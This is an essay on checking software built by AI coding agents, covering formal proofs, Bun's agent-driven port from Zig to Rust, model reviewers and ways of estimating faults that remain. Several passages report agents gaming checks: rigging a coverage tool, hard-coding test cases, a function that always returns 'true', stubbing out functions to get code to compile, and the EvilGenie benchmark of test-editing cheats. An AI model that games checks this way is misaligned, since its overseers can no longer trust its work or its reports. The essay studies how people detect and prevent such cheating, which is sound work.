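The case that proof will replace much of today's review is that agents produce code and mathematics faster than anyone can read them, and can now also produce the proofs, which used to take the most work. Anthropic argues that formal proof may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-generated results, although it still wants an explanation that people can follow. Buzzard expects formalisation to make refereeing far less painful. Results in software also support the case. Csmith and Claude's fuzzers both tested verified code hard, and almost all the faults they found were outside it.

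The counterargument is that proof moves the problem to the specification. According to kirancodes.me, verification depends on which questions people ask and which foundations they trust. Yang and colleagues warn that the specifications behind a verified compiler are complex and error-prone. Even a sound proof does not close the requirement gap or the model gap.

Moving the problem from the program to its specification is still worthwhile if the specification is much shorter. A reviewer can read the rule for sorting in a minute, however elaborate the sorting code is, and the round-trip theorem for lean-zip is four lines long. A complete specification for a payroll system might be nearly as long as the program and no easier to read. A team could still prove a few short properties that matter most, such as that no payment goes out twice and that the payslips add up to the total leaving the bank,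 but it would have to test or read the rest.

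## Supervising a long autonomous build

A person may be able to read all the code that the tests and proofs don't cover in a payroll program, but not in a build where agents finish hundreds of thousands of lines in days. People who build software this way disagree about how much of the code anyone has to read, and three of them published very different answers between early February and late March 2026.

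### Whether anyone has to read the code

Lattner, who leads the software company Modular, expects every employee to adopt AI tools. He holds engineers responsible for what the tools produce, which should be "understood, validated, and owned just as deeply as work written by hand". He wants agents to take over mechanical work such as rewrites and migrations so engineers can focus on design, tests and documentation. He argues that documentation now matters more, because agents extend a well-explained system easily but make a badly structured one more confusing.

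The rule is hard to follow at the speed agents work if "understood" means that somebody has read every line. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which three engineers directed Codex for five months and produced about a million lines of code. Reading it once at 400 lines an hour would take about 2,500 hours, nearly all the time three people work in five months. Engineers on such a project would have to understand the program mainly through its structure, interfaces and tests.

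Regehr relies more on automatic checks. He doesn't trust agents to choose well, so he wants to "take away the freedom to do the job badly" by having an oracle for every quality that matters. He calls complete control an aspiration, because some qualities, such as architecture and the polish of a graphical interface, still lack a good oracle. So he concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable where security or maintainability is important.

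Regehr also watches the agents work, and has seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the coverage tool and hard-code particular test cases into a program. He advises starting a long run only after seeing the agent use its tools successfully several times in a row.

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, goes much further. He is a co-founder of StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to other systems, and his AI team has two rules: people must not write the code, and people must not review it. The team found that agents cheated on narrow tests, for example with a function that always returned "true". It now judges the software as follows:

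1. The team collects *scenarios*, each a story of someone using the product from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase.
2. The software runs through the scenarios many times, connected to imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive.
3. A language model judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user.
4. The share of satisfactory runs, which the team calls *satisfaction*, replaces the usual verdict that all tests passed.

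The imitations let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. But they have the same weakness as mocks, because a wrong belief about how Slack behaves could end up in both the imitation and the product. The satisfaction score also counts every failure equally. If the score is 99 per cent over 1,000 runs, the ten failures could be untidy screens or people reading someone else's files. The judge can also miss failures. If 20 of the 1,000 runs are bad and the judge accepts half of them, the team sees only ten.

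McCarthy gives no figures for faults, so the method's reliability is unknown. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, places it at the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that nobody wrote the tests or built the imitation services by hand either, while the law assumes somebody looked at the work. If the software let the wrong person into a system, it would be hard to trace the error to anyone's decision.

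### Checking Bun's port to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that used strong automatic checks, AI reviewers and some human reading. Bun runs, bundles and tests JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused Bun's crashes and leaks. Sumner has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

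The agents kept the old program's structure and translated it file by file:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig code should translate into Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide, other Claude agents looked for flaws in it, and Sumner read it himself.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections.
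4. Similar groups of four worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then through the failing tests.
5. When Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code.

The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, with up to 64 agents running at once. Bun was unusually well suited to it. Its tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite has more than 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks.

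The merged change added about a million lines. Even if Sumner had read 400 lines an hour, day and night, he could have covered only about a tenth of them in 11 days. He did read a lot of the Rust code beside the Zig original, and he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

Watching the agents revealed that, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. The compiler could not have revealed this. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the agents had stopped doing this. He preferred correcting the instructions that produced bad code to repairing each instance by hand.

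### The faults that got through

By early July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions, or things that had worked before the port and then broke. They have fixed all 19. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One affected live reloading, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it:

1. A line in the Zig version added a file to the list of files to reload. The line was inside an assertion, which checked the result.
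2. Zig's assertion is an ordinary function, so the program always added the file.
3. The agents used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent. But Rust removes it from release builds, along with everything inside it.
4. Debug builds still worked, but in the version that users run, live reloading broke for some projects.

Two agents had reviewed every line, and both missed all 19 regressions. Comparing the two versions side by side would have shown nearly identical code.

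In another regression, the agents had set a storage size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects needed more than that, but the test suite evidently did not. Searching the comments for unfinished work could have found the mistake.

Bun (2026) announced the general release of version 1.4 on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list fixes for 202 issues and describe at least 15 as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could end too early, and a command for deleting a directory and its contents failed. The 15 can't be treated as a count of porting mistakes, because version 1.4 also added many features and rewrote some of Bun's network code, and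 the notes don't identify which regressions came from the port.

The port also brought improvements. Sumner reports that version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. In one test, after 2,000 builds of the same project, memory use reached 6,745 megabytes in the old version and 609 in the new one. Prisma, which tested a preview, found that a memory leak that had eventually killed the old version was gone. The 128 fixes and the 19 regressions aren't directly comparable, because the developers could test known bugs on both versions, whereas regressions are found only when somebody runs into them.

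Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has an interest too, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the test suite with a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. His objection is sound if the suite was supposed to show that Bun is correct. But the port aimed only to make the new version behave like the old one, and the suite is better evidence of that, though the 19 regressions show that it couldn't fully establish that either. Rust's compiler also rejects some kinds of mistakes that the tests had missed, but about 4 per cent of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler leaves some of those checks to the programmer.

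After the merge, Bun's developers completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing every parser in Bun. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

### What reverts and model reviewers miss

Human review is hard to sustain at this pace. Shortly before the 1.4 release, Piirainen, a critical user, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). Over the previous month, one bot had made 15,800 code changes and Sumner 790.

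A steady revert rate doesn't show that review is keeping up. Suppose a firm doubles its output with AI, and the share of changes that it later reverts doesn't rise. That would be evidence against an obvious collapse in quality, but a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault. If reviewers have less time for each change, they may notice a smaller share, as in this invented example:

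| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 5 | 15 |
| Faults noticed and reverted | 3 | 6 |
| Share of changes reverted | 3% | 3% |
| Faults left in the program | 2 | 9 |

The revert rate stays at 3 per cent while the number of hidden faults more than quadruples. The revert rate also excludes faults that developers fix with a new change.

Model reviewers can keep up with agents and find real faults. In one part of Bun's port, the new code asked a library to close a data channel and then immediately freed the channel's memory. The library finishes closing a channel slightly later, so it would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the fault. That agent saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. The reviewer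 in Heumann's game project read the other agents' justifications and tended to accept them. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer seems sensible, though two projects are not a controlled comparison.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well model judges detect cheating. The benchmark gave agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on by hard-coding the answers or editing the test files. The researchers compared held-out tests, model judges and a check for edited test files, and verified all three against human review. The judges were highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and held-out tests added very little. A judge that reads the code can see hard-coded answers, whereas a failed held-out test could also mean the agent made an honest mistake. However, the problems were short, and cheating is easier to recognise than an honest mistake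 in a large program. For example, nothing about Bun's `debug_assert!` line looked like cheating.

Measuring a reviewer's skill also takes care, because most changes are sound. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders judge 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree about the other 10, with each failing 5 that the other passes. They agree 90 per cent of the time, but two graders who failed a tenth of the items at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

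kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If one grader is a person who is always right, the other has caught only half of the ten bad items, despite agreeing 90 per cent of the time.

### A plan for the build

Since tests, model reviewers and people miss different faults, a long build needs all of them.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
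|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the acceptance criteria in advance, where agents can't edit them | Weakened tests and goals that shrink to fit the work | Requirements nobody wrote down | Time from someone who knows what the software is for |
| Hold back usage scenarios | Software fitted to the visible tests | Situations the writers didn't imagine | New scenarios for each round of repairs |
| Plant faults | Tests and reviewers that let faults through | Missing features, and faults unlike the planted ones | Computing time, and removing the faults afterwards |
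| Inspect the work early | Wrong designs and misread instructions | Faults that appear only when all the parts run together | Delay and attention |
| Read a sample, weighted by possible harm | Dangerous mistakes and poor structure | Faults in unread code, and those the reader overlooks | Expert time |
| Release in stages, with a way back | Faults that appear only in real use | Silent damage and rare attacks | A slower release and support for two versions |

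Acceptance criteria should come before the build because criteria written afterward tend to describe whatever the agents produced. For a new checkout program, they might require that it calculate the same prices as the old one for a year of past orders, load pages within a second, and never show one customer another's basket. Agents should be able to read the criteria but not change them or the system that runs them. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests ran and the result of each, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a pass.

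A failed criterion also has to stop the work. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection without blocking the change. A team can test for this by submitting a change that should fail and checking whether anything blocks it.

Criteria can be wrong, so agents need a way to challenge them. One of Bun's tests gave a parser 25,000 nested tables and expected it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust parser needed less memory for each level, so it read the whole input successfully and failed the test. A person should decide whether to change a test like that.

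Scenarios for the second step should be based on the requirements and preferably written by a person or a different model. Held-out tests become less reliable as their results influence the work, so the team should hide the results and replace any scenario that has guided a repair.

Before relying on its tests and scenarios, the team can plant faults to measure how many they detect. If they catch 30 of 40, about a quarter of similar faults would escape, though with so few planted, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent. The team can also measure its reviewers by putting the same faults into changes they review. Ordinary changes are less useful for this because defects in them can be rare. In another of Jarmak's examples, only 20 of 1,000 items have defects, so a typical sample of 100 contains two, and missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage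 points.

### Early checks and sampled reading

A wrong design is easiest to correct before the agents have built much on it. Nguyen's agent spent 33 sessions adjusting a physics program whose design could never have worked. Bun's trial on three files was a sensible precaution, but a trial that small reveals only very common mistakes. If a bad translation rule affected one file in ten, a trial of three files would have a 27 per cent chance of including an affected file, and a trial of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance. The full run can also fail in ways that a trial doesn't show. About two minutes into Bun's full run, Sumner found agents interfering with one another's unfinished work through their shared version-control system.

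Later checks have to catch changes that break existing features. Carlini added automatic checks for this when his compiler agents kept breaking working code. He also let each agent run a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise when something had broken, but different agents got different samples. If 16 agents each ran a random 10 per cent, any given test would have an 81 per cent chance of being run, so the team would still need to run the full suite regularly.

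Someone also has to read part of the code, if only to judge its structure. Suppose a team has 40 hours to review a program of 100,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour it can read 16,000, so a random sample would give each line a 16 per cent chance of being read. If 6,000 lines handle payments, logins and the deletion of data, the team could read all of those and still sample 10,000 of the other 94,000. It would then read any faulty line in the payment code, while the chance of reading each remaining line would fall only from 16 to 11 per cent.

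Part of the sample should stay random because the team may misjudge where the danger is. In Cloudflare's web framework, for example, one serious flaw came from the code that decodes web addresses. A random sample also lets the team estimate how many changes have serious faults. If a reader examines 60 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious fault, the rule of three puts the share with such faults below about 5 per cent, assuming the reader would have recognised one. If the reader recognises only half of such faults, the limit is about 10 per cent.

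### Estimating the faults that two reviewers missed

Before release, the team will want to know how many faults remain. Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough figure, by a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, then 15 is half the total, so

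total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

Together, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves about 5 unfound. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true number of unfound faults anywhere from none to about 11. The team also has to remove false alarms before counting.

The method assumes that a fault one reviewer has found is no easier than any other for the second reviewer to find. Two copies of one model don't meet this condition, because they tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the program has 60 faults, and 30 are of a kind that the model never notices. Of the other 30, one copy finds 20 and the other finds 15, including 10 that both find. The calculation gives a total of 30 faults, with 5 not yet found, but 35 actually remain.

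The copies may also agree too often about the faults they can see. If 14 faults were on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 21.4. The reviewers would have found 21 between them, so the program would seem to have almost no faults left to find.

More generally, let p be the chance that a copy finds a particular fault. With two equally good copies, the estimate will be close to

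true total × (average of p)² ÷ (average of p²).

If p is the chance that a copy finds a given fault, the average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average p, so the estimate is too low unless every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose each copy has a 0.5 chance of finding each of half the faults and no chance of finding the rest. The average p is 0.25, which squared is 0.0625, while the average of p² is 0.125, so the estimate is half the true total.

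A person or a different model makes a better second reviewer, although their errors will probably still correlate somewhat with the first reviewer's. Reviewers with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If one looks for security holes and the other for slow code, the estimate will be far too high because their lists will hardly overlap. A high estimate from two copies of one model is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't justify stopping.

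### Releasing in stages

Some faults will appear only once people are using the software, so it helps to release it to a small group first. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000, and the full product has a million sessions a day. Releasing the software to 1 per cent of users gives 10,000 sessions on the first day and a 63 per cent chance that the fault occurs at least once. After a week, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Somebody still has to notice the fault and report it, which is unlikely if it silently changes a stored number.

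Bun's Rust version reached users in stages. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code began using it on 17 June, two months before the general release. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the unreleased version number inside his copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Other users could install a preview.

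A single application uses only some of Bun's features, and previews reach only some of its users' computers. After the general release, Bun's developers fixed regressions that included failed network name lookups on Macs with certain private networks and failed builds in Windows folders opened from Linux. Early users had evidently not reported these problems in time, perhaps because few of them had such setups.

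If a release goes wrong, users need to be able to return to the previous version, as Bun's users could return to the last version written in Zig. But going back doesn't undo damage the new version has already done. A checkout program may have charged the wrong amounts, and a faulty database may have lost records, so the team also needs backups that the agents can't reach. Jarmak describes an incident in which the main data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure, and observes that warning an agent in its instructions doesn't make it unable to do damage. The team should also test restoring a backup before the release, because the recovery procedure can have faults too.
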